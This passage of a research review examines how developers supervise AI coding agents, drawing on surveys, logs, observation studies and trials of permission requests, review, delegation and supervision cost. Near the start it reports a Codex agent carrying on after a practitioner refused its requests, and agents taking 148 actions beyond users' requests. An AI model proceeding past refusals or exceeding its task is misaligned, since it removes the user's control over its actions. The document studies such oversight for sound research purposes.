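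Developers may not do what they say. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Letting agents act without asking, nicknamed "YOLO mode", contributed to the problems in 80 reports, and uninformative permission requests contributed in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The reports show that a developer can read a request carefully and still not know what approving it will do. They cover only cases that went wrong, so they give no failure rate.

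Refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what it asked to do, either. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. Codex may have found a legitimate alternative, but the practitioner could not tell whether it had respected the refusals.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recorded what people actually approved in an experiment comparing three ways of controlling an agent. The 113 participants had no professional software background. One group wrote rules in advance, stating whether the agent could always take a kind of action, had to ask first, or could never take it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was at work. In that group, the agent carried out 148 actions that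 went beyond the user's request, and users had approved 133 of them at the time.

Professional developers would probably recognise more of the dangers than these participants did. But the experiment shows why "I make the agent ask first" is weak evidence of control, since asking only helps if the person sometimes says no.

### Which claims about control hold up

The claim that developers steer agents by correcting them has the strongest support. It appears in interviews and observations, and logs from hundreds of repositories show users objecting in nearly half of turns, even when the agent writes all the code. The logs don't rely on developers' accounts of their own work, and the users were not performing for a researcher.

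Professional developers do plan, but it is safer to say that they decide the direction as they work than that they plan everything first. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research on 11,579 sessions in code editors, which found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and instead refine their requests as they see results. This seems to conflict with the emphasis on planning in interviews, but the professionals who were observed often planned on a small scale too. Huang and colleagues watched 13 developers, only three of whom saved their plans to files, and the median participant's largest prompt or plan had four steps. Logs also don't record planning that happens on paper, in a meeting or in the developer's head.

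Nine of the 13 observed developers reviewed every change, all of them working in fields they knew well. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, watched the agent's decisions and the program's output and did not necessarily read the code. Two of those three also refused to let the agent install some software packages. The best performers in the study by Qiao and colleagues relied on similar checks. These developers still exercised control, though not through line-by-line review, so the claim that developers review every change does not hold in general.

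The evidence of control is weakest for what agents do outside the code. Interviews and observations mostly show how developers protect the design and quality of their software, and developers often don't take the same care over commands and data access. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who grant more autonomy make up for it with stricter limits or closer checks elsewhere. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type they tested, developers who granted more autonomy also approved more without close review. Greater autonomy was not significantly associated with using any safeguard.

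Descriptions of professional developers as a group also leave out large differences between them. In the same survey, how much autonomy an agent got depended far more on the developer than on the type of activity. Two colleagues may therefore give the same agent very different freedom on the same kind of task. A team that wants consistent control would have to agree on permissions rather than leave them to each developer.

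## Whether practice has changed since 2025

The 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed in 2025 used models that are now several generations old. Eight used Claude Sonnet 4, and two used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A sceptic can therefore argue that these developers kept control only because of their agents' limitations, and that the finding no longer applies. Ververs and colleagues argue more generally that research on coding agents lags far behind practice, especially since the improvements of November 2025, because the tools develop faster than studies are published. Even in 2025, one developer told Huang and colleagues that tasks had needed to be "pretty small" a few months earlier, but that newer models could handle larger ones.

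Huang and colleagues accept that better tools may have changed which tasks suit agents and how much code people need to read, but they still expect production software to need human supervision. They also offer their study as a reference point for later comparisons.

Their prediction would be almost impossible to refute if merely clicking a merge button counted as "supervision". To test it usefully, researchers have to ask separately who sets the goal, who decides what evidence is enough, who examines the code and who releases it.

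### From four bloggers to 242 respondents

The study by Ververs and colleagues comes closest to such a test. The researchers began with the 2025 writings of their four early adopters, Ronacher, Steinberger, Hashimoto and Willison, plus one recorded coding session. They chose these four because each had a strong reputation before coding agents existed, described real software, admitted failures and had no ties to tool vendors. They labelled each paragraph by its main action or responsibility and grouped the labels into nine categories, such as prompting and accountability.

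From this material, the researchers predicted how the four bloggers would have answered 15 of the 19 survey questions about who should do what. Ronacher and Hashimoto, for example, described cutting work into pieces they could review, so the researchers predicted that all four bloggers would assign this job to the person. They made no prediction for the other four questions because the bloggers disagreed or had written too little. On safety boundaries, for instance, Willison argued for running agents in a sandbox, while Steinberger was building an assistant with full access to all his computers.

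Survey respondents answered on a scale from 1 (the human alone) to 5 (the agent alone), with 3 meaning "about equally". The researchers averaged the answers to each question and classed an average below 2.5 as human, from 2.5 to 3.5 as shared, and above 3.5 as agent. To allow for chance variation, they counted a prediction as confirmed only if the whole 95% confidence interval around the average lay in the predicted region, and as rejected only if the whole interval lay in another region. The result was inconclusive if the interval crossed a boundary or the answers split into two opposing camps.

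Splitting work into reviewable chunks averaged 3.21 (interval 3.02 to 3.40). The whole interval lies in the shared region, so the prediction of "human" failed. Writing prompts averaged 2.35, but its interval (2.19 to 2.52) just crossed the boundary, so the prediction of "human" was inconclusive, even though 64% of agent users had chosen the human side.

### What stayed with people and what moved

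Among the 171 agent users, 11 predictions held, two failed and two were inconclusive. Here are 13 of the 19 activities, with the share of agent users who gave each one wholly or mainly to the person, equally to both, or wholly or mainly to the agent:

| Activity | Person | Both equally | Agent | Prediction from 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what counts as acceptable use of AI | 90% | 8% | 2% | Person | Confirmed |
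| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% | Person | Confirmed |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% | Person | Confirmed |
| Deciding when and why to refactor | 74% | 17% | 9% | Person | Confirmed |
| Defining what counts as evidence that a change works | 73% | 16% | 11% | Person | Confirmed |
| Designing sandboxes and safety boundaries | 69% | 17% | 14% | None | None |
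| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% | Person | Rejected |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% | Both | Confirmed |
| Splitting work into reviewable chunks | 27% | 30% | 43% | Person | Rejected |
| Carrying out setup and configuration | 22% | 17% | 61% | None | None |
| Implementing a change and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% | Agent | Confirmed |
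| Carrying out mechanical refactoring and fixes | 8% | 14% | 78% | Agent | Confirmed |
| Building throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% | Agent | Confirmed |

Both failed predictions concern work that the bloggers did themselves but that the 2026 respondents, on average, would share with agents. Ververs and colleagues attribute this difference to agents having become better at planning and handling context. That is plausible, but the survey did not ask respondents for their reasons.

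A "shared" result is an average, however, and can hide disagreement. Only 26% of agent users thought the person and the agent should judge equally which information matters, fewer than favored the person and fewer than favored the agent. Applied literally, the researchers' rule about opposing camps would leave both this question and the one about reviewing changes without a verdict. The answers do show that agent users no longer agree that judging information is the person's job.

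The rule also hides gradual change, because averages of 1.2 and 2.2 both count as human. A confirmed prediction therefore shows only that a task stayed on the same side of the line. Deciding when to refactor averaged 2.13, which is closer to "mainly the human, with help from the agent" than to the human alone. Ververs and colleagues conclude that agents are now much more involved even in the tasks people keep for themselves. They may well be right, but the bloggers never rated themselves on the scale, so nobody can calculate the size of the shift.

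The researchers discarded 33 respondents who gave the same answer to every question about who does what. Most had probably answered carelessly, but this rule would also have excluded anyone who sincerely wanted the agent to do all 19 activities alone.

### Deciding and carrying out

In the survey, people still make the decisions at the start and end of a task, while the agent takes over the work in between. For the online shop's cancellation feature, the developer would decide that customers can cancel until the warehouse packs the order, and would also decide what a test has to show. The agent would find the relevant code, write the change and run the tests. The developer would then decide whether to release the change.

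Several pairs of questions suggest a slightly different dividing line, between deciding what to do and doing it, at any stage of the work. For example, people decide when to refactor and design the safety boundaries, while agents do the refactoring and set up the environment. At the end of a task, people share the work of looking for problems with agents but keep the final judgment. An agent can therefore do much of the checking while a person decides whether the checks are good enough.

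The two activities that moved are exceptions, because both involve judgment. But they concern how to organise the agent's work, not what a task must achieve or whether to ship the result. A developer can let an agent choose which files to read and still reject what it produces.

This division between deciding and carrying out comes partly from the questionnaire, which told respondents that many activities have both parts and asked them to rate only the part that a question named. At work the two are harder to separate. For example, an agent that implements the cancellation rule also decides, in effect, what happens to an order the warehouse is already packing, unless someone has specified that.

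### Different people at different times

The two failed predictions could reflect changes over the year, differences between the people studied, or both. Ververs and colleagues compared four prominent bloggers with a broad group that they recruited through their own networks and LinkedIn. Nobody asked the same people twice.

The survey's results depended heavily on who answered. Its 69 non-users ranked the activities in much the same order as the agent users but left far more to the human. On splitting work into chunks, non-users averaged 2.35, against 3.21 for agent users. On judging which information matters, 78% of non-users chose the human side, against 46% of agent users. These gaps appeared within one survey, in August and September 2026, so a similar gap between bloggers in 2025 and respondents in 2026 need not reflect a change over time.

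The bias could run in either direction. Expert bloggers may insist on splitting work themselves when ordinary developers never did. Or, as early adopters, they may have delegated more in 2025 than most of their colleagues, in which case the comparison understates how much typical practice has changed.

For similar reasons, the greater diversity of views that Ververs and colleagues see in 2026 is weak evidence of change, since 171 people will almost always hold more varied views than four. The country where respondents work seems to matter less. Of those who named a country, 63% worked in Germany, but the average answers of this group never differed from everyone else's by more than about a third of a point.

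### How many developers use agents

The clearest change since 2025 is that more developers use agents. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which had more than 49,000 respondents, 31% of developers reported using AI agents. Wu and colleagues cite a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did. The smaller survey may have reached a different mix of developers, but the increase is too large to dismiss easily.

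Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. These figures can miss developers whose tools leave no trace in public code, a problem that company records avoid. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, using records that showed who had access to an agent and who used it. The data run from 5 January to 29 April 2026, when Microsoft was introducing Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, an agent that developers run from the terminal.

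Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that coworkers' behaviour was the strongest predictor of whether an engineer tried Copilot CLI. If more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used the tool in the previous two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as if none had. The odds were also 82% higher if the engineer's own manager used it. The researchers cannot tell whether engineers influenced each other or like-minded engineers worked together, and they note that a manager's use may act as an instruction.

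Whether engineers kept using the tool depended more on how they worked. The researchers counted engineers as continuing users if they used it on at least five of their first 14 days. Engineers who had merged the most code beforehand were more likely to keep using it. Those who already used Copilot in their code editor were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they had a familiar alternative.

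This pattern complicates comparisons between years. If agents spread through teams and managers, the users of 2026 include many people who would not have sought one out in 2025. Average practice could then change even if no individual developer works differently.

### More changes to check

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also estimated how adoption affected output. They used the records of engineers who had neither tool to project how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without the tools. The adopters merged about 24% more than projected (95% interval, 14.5% to 33.7%), with no clear decline in the increase over the four months.

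If reviewers spent the same total time as before on changes of the same size, 24% more pull requests would leave about a fifth less time for each one. The teams may instead have spent longer on review or passed some of it to agents. The study does not measure supervision, so it is unclear which happened.

In comments from 609 people who had attended an internal event on coding agents, one person thought the tools suited senior developers, who can break work into smaller pieces for the AI and then review the results for "correctness, completeness, and sanity". A principal-level engineer said that coding assignments often took five to ten clarifying prompts and several more to report errors. Each round lasted 10 to 15 minutes, which the engineer spent in meetings and reviewing other people's work. Another commenter had made changes in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, including a reorganisation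 of a huge test project that they would never have attempted before.

In these accounts, people still break up, correct and review the work, while agents write more of the code. However, one of the researchers selected the quotations, and people who attend an event about agents are likely to be enthusiastic about agents. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools and owns GitHub.

A smaller interview study, *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), supports the same reading. Its 20 participants build software-engineering agents, and 18 of them also use such agents in their daily work, so they should be among the first to notice if developers no longer needed to check agents' work. One said that they now write code effortlessly but "put a lot of effort into reviewing it". These builders had gone from using evaluation as a final check to using it to steer each round of work. The participant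 with the longest career thought the job "hasn't really changed in 44 years", apart from how much gets done in two weeks.

### How the 2025 prediction has fared

Developers now seem to delegate a wider range of tasks, as Huang and colleagues expected. In their 2025 survey, four respondents said agents were unsuitable for complex refactoring and one said they were suitable. A year later, Ververs and colleagues found that almost all heavy agent users were comfortable fully delegating substantial coding work, a category that included larger features, larger refactorings and tricky bugs. Non-users would mostly delegate only small, well-defined tasks.

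Line-by-line review has probably declined too, although the evidence is indirect. In 2025, nine of the 13 observed developers reviewed every change, and Huang and colleagues cite a study from the same year in which 75% of open-source developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. In the 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of it. The questions differed, and the earlier studies concentrated on experienced developers, so part of the gap may not reflect a decline. In the 2026 survey, 63% also compared the agent's output with the requirements, slightly more than the share who inspected diffs.

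People still supervise agents more closely when deciding what to do than when carrying it out. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, agents got the least freedom in planning and the most in testing, although 13% of respondents let agents plan independently and 12% supervised testing closely. Anthropic's measured split between planning and execution decisions also fits this pattern, but its figures pool sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, so they cannot show whether the balance shifted after the November improvements.

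A minority of developers no longer fits the pattern that Huang and colleagues found in 2025. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, about one in seven agent users would share with the agent the final judgment on whether to ship, or leave that judgment mostly or entirely to the agent. One respondent's dream was "0% collab 100% divide", with the agent understanding the intent and doing the job. In December 2025, Ronacher wrote that he still reviewed a lot, but that he had seen people give in to the machine completely and that some of them were "quite successful". He did not yet know how to reason about this.

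In the survey, 86% said the person *should* make the final judgment, but some of them may approve changes with little thought. The results support the prediction that people will want to keep the decision to ship, but they are weaker evidence that people will keep making it carefully, particularly as the number of changes grows.

Some respondents described their way of working as provisional because agents keep improving. But how much more they delegate may not depend only on reliability. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions people could limit, observe or undo.

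## Whether close supervision gives better results

Developers who supervise agents closely may be wrong to do so, because checking takes time from other work and may catch too few faults to be worth it. To find out, researchers have to compare closely and loosely supervised work by how often it succeeds, how many faults remain and how much of the developer's time it takes.

### Nineteen developers and 33 issues

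*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) observed 19 professional developers at Microsoft in early 2025. The developers used Cursor's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 33 open issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, in open-source projects they had already contributed to. Only three had used Cursor before. Sessions lasted about an hour, and the researchers asked them to use the agent for everything except small manual changes.

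An issue counted as solved if the developer was satisfied with the change and would submit it, in some cases after further tests or setup outside the session. Developers solved 16 of 29 issues, or 55%, not counting four they dropped for outside reasons, such as doubting that the reported problem was real.

Some developers made a one-shot request by giving the agent the whole issue description. Others divided the issue into subtasks and moved on only when they were satisfied with the last one. The incremental developers were more successful but did more work, with an average of 11 prompts per issue compared with seven. Kumar and colleagues also compared issues by what else the developer did:

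| What the developer did | Success rate | Comparison group | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided the issue into subtasks | 83% | Made a one-shot request | 38% |
| Wrote some of the code by hand | 79% (11 of 14) | Wrote none | 33% (5 of 15) |
| Gave the agent expert knowledge of the code | 64% (14 of 22) | Gave none | 29% (2 of 7) |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 53% (10 of 19) | Did neither | 60% (6 of 10) |

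Developers also succeeded more often when they asked the agent to revise its code. They solved only 30% of the issues in which they never asked for changes.

Developers who contributed knowledge and code did better, but those who tested by hand did not, as the last row of the table shows. This weakens the study as evidence for close checking, although developers may have tested most when something had already gone wrong.

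These results are only suggestive, because developers chose their own approach. One said they would trust the agent with a self-contained issue but had to guide it when an issue involved several parts of the codebase. If others did the same, the one-shot requests covered easier issues, and the real advantage of working incrementally is larger than it looks. But developers who know a project well may find it easier to divide an issue and to solve it. Writing code by hand may also be a result of success, since a developer is more likely to finish a nearly correct fix than a hopeless one.

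Success also varied with the type of issue. Developers fixed all five bugs that concerned only the user interface, but only five of the 13 others. With so few issues, one more success could shift a percentage by several points, and Kumar and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions.

The study also had no group that worked without supervision. Participants followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts and read the diff after 67% of responses that changed code. The results are therefore better evidence about the size of each step than about whether anyone needs to watch or review the work.

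Newer models have also long since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kumar and colleagues expect their findings to last because people change more slowly than models. That is reasonable for problems such as an agent not knowing a project's unwritten conventions, but much less reasonable for the 38% success rate. The issues in the study were meant to take less than an hour, and OpenAI's newer agents often finish longer tasks without help.

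### Results in the SWE-chat logs

SWE-chat covers thousands of real sessions with newer models. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions by who wrote the committed code, and the September 2026 version gives these results:

| Measure | Person wrote all the code | Shared | Agent-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| New security findings per 1,000 added lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Median model cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
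| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| Share of the agent's lines that users committed | None | 55.9% | 65.0% |

The researchers counted security warnings by running Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, on each project before and after every commit. Agent-written sessions introduced 3.8 times as many warnings per line as sessions in which a person wrote everything, and 3.2 times as many as shared sessions. Not every warning is a flaw that an attacker could use.

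Differences in the type of task could explain much of this gap. A third of all new findings came from one rule about GitHub Actions, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically for a project. The rule flags scripts that refer to outside code by a version label, because the label's owner could later attach it to different code. Developers may well leave the routine job of setting up such scripts entirely to an agent. Baumann and colleagues adjusted their cost comparison for the type of request and project, but they report no such adjustment for security findings.

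The comparison also depends on what the other sessions contain. The rate across all commits is 0.13, barely higher than the rate when people write all the code. If that is total findings divided by total lines, agent-written sessions can account for at most about 6% of the added lines, although they make up 41% of sessions. The other sessions would then have to include some very large commits. Copied libraries or generated files would add many lines and perhaps few findings, which would make those sessions look safer than they were.

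The ratio has also changed between versions. In the April version, as quoted in a comment on the blog of Kilo, a company that sells a coding agent, agent-written sessions had about nine times as many findings per line as human-only ones. Agent-written sessions had more findings per line in both versions, but later estimates of the ratio will probably differ from 3.8.

Agent-written sessions used a median of 2.7 million tokens per 100 committed lines, about three times as many as shared sessions, and a difference remained after the researchers' adjustment. But they divided the agent's tokens by all committed lines, including any that the person wrote. If an agent writes 50 lines and the developer adds another 50, the number of tokens per line halves, because the developer's typing uses none. The time figures also leave out coding before and after the session.

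Across all sessions, 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into commits, up from 44.3% in the April version. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher survival rate in agent-written sessions could mean that the agent's output was better or that users scrutinised it less. The higher rate also follows partly from the definitions, because a developer who rewrites several of the agent's lines lowers the survival rate and usually turns an agent-written session into a shared one.

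None of these figures compares close with loose supervision, because who wrote the code does not show how closely anyone checked it.

Agent-written code can also do well under ordinary project rules. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all from popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant. The agents worked mainly on repetitive, well-structured tasks, and the comparison included only changes that projects had accepted. Careful choice of tasks, review before merging and good code from the agents could each explain the result.

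### Whether closer checking catches more

Supervision can only improve the code if developers notice what is wrong with it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke a requirement. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

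Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with agents made no clear difference.

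Participants were poor judges of whether they had checked enough. When they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases.

Participants' attention also seemed to fade quickly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern is real, better agents will make supervision harder, because developers will go longer between failures that remind them to look closely.

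### What supervision costs

The best-known measurement of how AI tools affect developers' speed is now out of date. From February to June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. They accepted less than 44% of the generated code and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI code.

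Checking and repair therefore used up some of the time that AI could have saved. But the trial compared AI with no AI, so it could not show whether the developers would have done better by checking less. It did show that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, so their impressions of whether supervision is worth the effort may also be unreliable.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI than without it (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the experiment had begun to exclude the people and tasks that gained most from AI.

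More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put some off too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Time was also harder to measure because developers worked on other things while an agent ran.

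METR concluded that it had to change the experiment's design and is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning developers rather than individual tasks to the AI or no-AI condition. Surveys give much higher figures. In May, METR (2026) reported that respondents estimated a median threefold increase in speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the change in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

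Supervision takes time, and it can also add to stress and fatigue. In *When Help Hurts*, an experiment by Fan, Liu and colleagues reviewed by CHI 2026 map, 60 people did three Python tasks with and without AI assistants. The assistants lowered the immediate workload and improved speed and correctness, but stress and fatigue rose over the session. The work of checking, which Fan and colleagues estimated from signs such as failed runs, pauses and repeated rewriting, partly explained the rise. The experiment tested assistants rather than agents, and the tasks were short.

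*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports the opposite effect, that AI help increased workload when people had to understand existing code, whatever their experience. They still had to read the code, and they also had to compare it with the AI's account. The two results may differ because an assistant that writes code removes some work even though it adds checking, while people trying to understand code still have to read all of it.

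Developers' accounts suggest that accountability adds to the strain. An interviewee in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said, "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it", and felt that AI had made them work harder, partly because being able to do more made them feel they should. Wu and colleagues also note that agents may reduce developers' direct workload but add the work of supervising the agents. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed engineers at two points in time and found that the balance of their work shifted from creating code to verifying it, although code review did not increase. Reviewing can therefore become the main part of a developer's day simply because they write less code.

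Many experienced users seem to want something between constant supervision and none. Of 21 surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Yet 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, which check-ins at milestones would not necessarily catch.

### Experiments that come close

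No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned developers to supervise an agent closely or loosely. Existing experiments mostly vary the tool. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compares an agent with a less autonomous assistant. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compares Claude Code with an assistant built around design decisions, with the same developers using both.

The randomised trial closest to this question is reported in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so its users had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students built a browser game similar to noughts and crosses, then answered questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to extend it without an agent.

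The agent group finished the game faster and more accurately but understood the code much less well. They did little better on the extension, even though they started it with more complete programs. Within the agent group, students who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, but students chose whether to accept edits this way, and weaker or less interested students may have been more likely to do it.

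The agent showed the students every edit as a diff and summarised its work, but being able to review the code evidently did not give them the understanding that came from writing it. Developers who supervise closely to understand the code may therefore learn less from reading diffs than they expect, although professionals probably read diffs better than students do.

### An experiment that would decide

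A decisive experiment would give every developer the same agent and vary only the supervision. For each task, one group might approve a plan, have the agent work in small steps and read every diff. A second might approve the plan, let the agent finish and read only the changes to risky parts of the code. A third might make a single request and judge the result by running the software and its tests.

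The participants should be professionals working on real tasks in codebases they know. METR's experience suggests that they should submit their tasks before the random assignment, and that the researchers should count every task, even those the developers abandon. Fewer people would probably refuse to take part than in METR's study, since nobody would have to work without AI. Some would object to releasing code they had not read, so the experiment could use copies of their projects.

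An experiment comparing close and loose supervision would need screen recordings, because developers may not follow their instructions. Someone told not to read the code may look anyway, and someone told to read all of it may start skimming after a few days. Researchers would also use the recordings to measure the time each developer spent planning, watching, reviewing and correcting, since total time is misleading when developers do other work while the agent runs.

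Reviewers who did not know which group a change came from would then look for faults. Some faults appear only when somebody builds on the code, so a few months later the researchers could ask both the original developer and a colleague to extend it. That would also test whether close supervision had helped the developer understand the code better.

The experiment would need a manageable number of tasks. Suppose 20% of loosely supervised changes contain a serious fault and close supervision halves that share. Researchers would need about 200 tasks in each of three groups, or 600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each developer's tasks tend to turn out alike. METR's follow-up collected more than 800. The models would be out of date by the time the last results came in, so researchers would have to repeat at least part of the experiment with newer ones.

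Even with a clear result, whether close supervision is worthwhile would depend on the software. If it took 20 extra minutes per task and prevented one serious fault in every ten tasks, a developer would spend 200 extra minutes for each fault prevented. That would probably be worthwhile for the code that handles an online shop's refunds, but it would be a waste of time for a prototype that the developer will soon throw away.

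## What small qualitative studies can establish

Much of the evidence that developers keep control of coding agents comes from studies that observed or interviewed fewer than 20 people. Several of those people used agents that are now well out of date. The table lists the main studies, including two larger surveys from 2026:

| Study | Fieldwork | Agents or models | People | Recruitment | Method |
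|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Early 2025 | Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | Microsoft staff who contributed to its open-source projects | Observation, about an hour |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | July–August 2025 | Participants' own agents | 17 | Professional contacts and people they suggested | Interviews, one hour |
| Huang and colleagues, observations | August–October 2025 | Mostly Cursor or Claude Code, often with Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | Almost all through the researchers' networks | Observation (45 minutes) and interview (30 minutes) |
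| Huang and colleagues, survey | August–October 2025 | Mostly Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor | 99 | Emails to users of AI-related GitHub projects | Mostly open questions |
| Park and colleagues | Published in 2026 | Mostly Codex or Claude Code | 19 | University forums, South Korean developer communities, LinkedIn | Observation (about 40 minutes) and workflow diagrams |
| Ververs and colleagues | August–September 2026 | Various, with 69 non-users | 242 | Personal networks and LinkedIn groups | Survey |
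| Wu and colleagues | August–September 2026 | Mostly Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Codex | 203 | LinkedIn posts, referrals and Prolific | Survey |

Three of the four studies that observed or interviewed developers finished before agents improved in November 2025. They can still show why developers read diffs, but not how much reading the agents of late 2026 require. More generally, research on AI tools for developers relies heavily on self-reports and short studies of individuals, according to a review cited in *AIDev* (2026).

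### Who takes part

For their survey, Huang and colleagues emailed 4,141 GitHub users who had recently contributed to, bookmarked or copied AI-related projects. About 6% responded. The researchers wanted enthusiasts because they would have more to report about strategies, but concede that enthusiasts are less suitable for studying how developers feel about agents. The respondents' average enjoyment rating of 5.1 out of 6 is therefore weak evidence about developers in general.

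This bias may strengthen the finding about control. People keen to follow these projects would presumably delegate more than most developers, yet they also described planning and checking. The 13 observed developers had taken up AI tools mainly because their workplaces required it, and they worked in much the same way. But the study excluded anyone who had never used an agent, and developers who had tried one and given up had little reason to answer.

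All 19 developers observed by Kumar and colleagues worked at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Developers at the same company share security rules, tools and budgets. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that cost mattered little to their participants' oversight, because most worked at firms with generous usage limits. A freelancer who pays for every run might plan more carefully to avoid a second attempt, or skip having another agent review the code. The five interviewees from other firms described experiences similar to those of the Microsoft developers, but five people are too few to rule out large differences between companies.

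Men made up 12 of the 13 developers Huang and colleagues observed and 97 of the 99 they surveyed, compared with about 91% of developers worldwide in 2024. Each group included only one woman, so the study cannot show whether women supervise agents differently. Kumar and colleagues sought a more diverse group and recruited five women, still too few for a useful comparison.

Recruiting people with different levels of experience does not isolate the effect of experience if each group contains only one person. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) describes a study of four engineers at a software company in the Philippines, one from each of four experience bands. If the engineer with more than ten years' experience read the agent's output more closely than the one with less than a year, experience might explain the difference, but so might temperament. The paper's title suggests the opposite of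 Huang and colleagues' finding that professionals control their agents, but both can be true of the people each study covered.

### What fits into one session

Researchers often let participants choose their own tasks, because people work more naturally on code they know and care about. But the resulting tasks exclude some kinds of work. Park and colleagues required tasks to have a clear goal, involve no confidential information and take about 40 minutes. Kumar and colleagues wanted issues that developers could solve in less than an hour by editing code. Huang and colleagues accepted unfinished tasks, but five of their 13 participants brought projects from outside their jobs.

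A developer at the online shop could show a researcher the cancellation button, but probably couldn't show the payment system, which is confidential, or a two-week database migration. The developer might supervise the agent most strictly on the payment system and least strictly in the middle of the migration, when they are tired of approving changes. Participants may also choose tasks they expect to go well in front of a researcher.

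Huang and colleagues observed only one session per participant, so they also asked participants about their general experience. The answers fill some of the gaps, but they rely on participants' memory rather than direct observation.

Instructions to participants can also change what researchers see. In pilot sessions for the study by Kumar and colleagues, some developers stopped using the agent once they had started editing by hand, so the researchers asked later participants to limit manual changes. This kept the study focused on agent use, but it discouraged developers from ceasing to delegate, which is one of the clearest ways to keep control.

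### Being watched

People may work more carefully when someone is watching. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), for which a researcher spent time with development teams, warns that participants might have reviewed code more meticulously to seem competent to the researcher and their peers. In *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), only one reviewer mentioned being highly aware of the observer and possibly being more thorough as a result, though others may have changed their behaviour without noticing.

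The size of the observer effect is hard to predict. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a review of 19 studies that found no single observer effect, so researchers cannot assume that being watched makes developers more careful by a fixed amount.

Two of the studies in the table show how difficult it is to identify the effect of being observed afterwards. Developers observed by Kumar and colleagues followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts, whereas those interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said they rarely watched. Most people in both studies worked at Microsoft in 2025. Observation may explain part of the difference, because a developer who is sharing a screen and thinking aloud can hardly turn to something else. But most of the observed developers were also new to Cursor, and Kumar and colleagues counted simply waiting for the agent to finish as following it live.

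A researcher's presence affects some kinds of evidence less than others. A developer can read a diff more slowly while being watched, but an instruction file written months earlier shows a habit that predates the study.

### Answers that sound responsible

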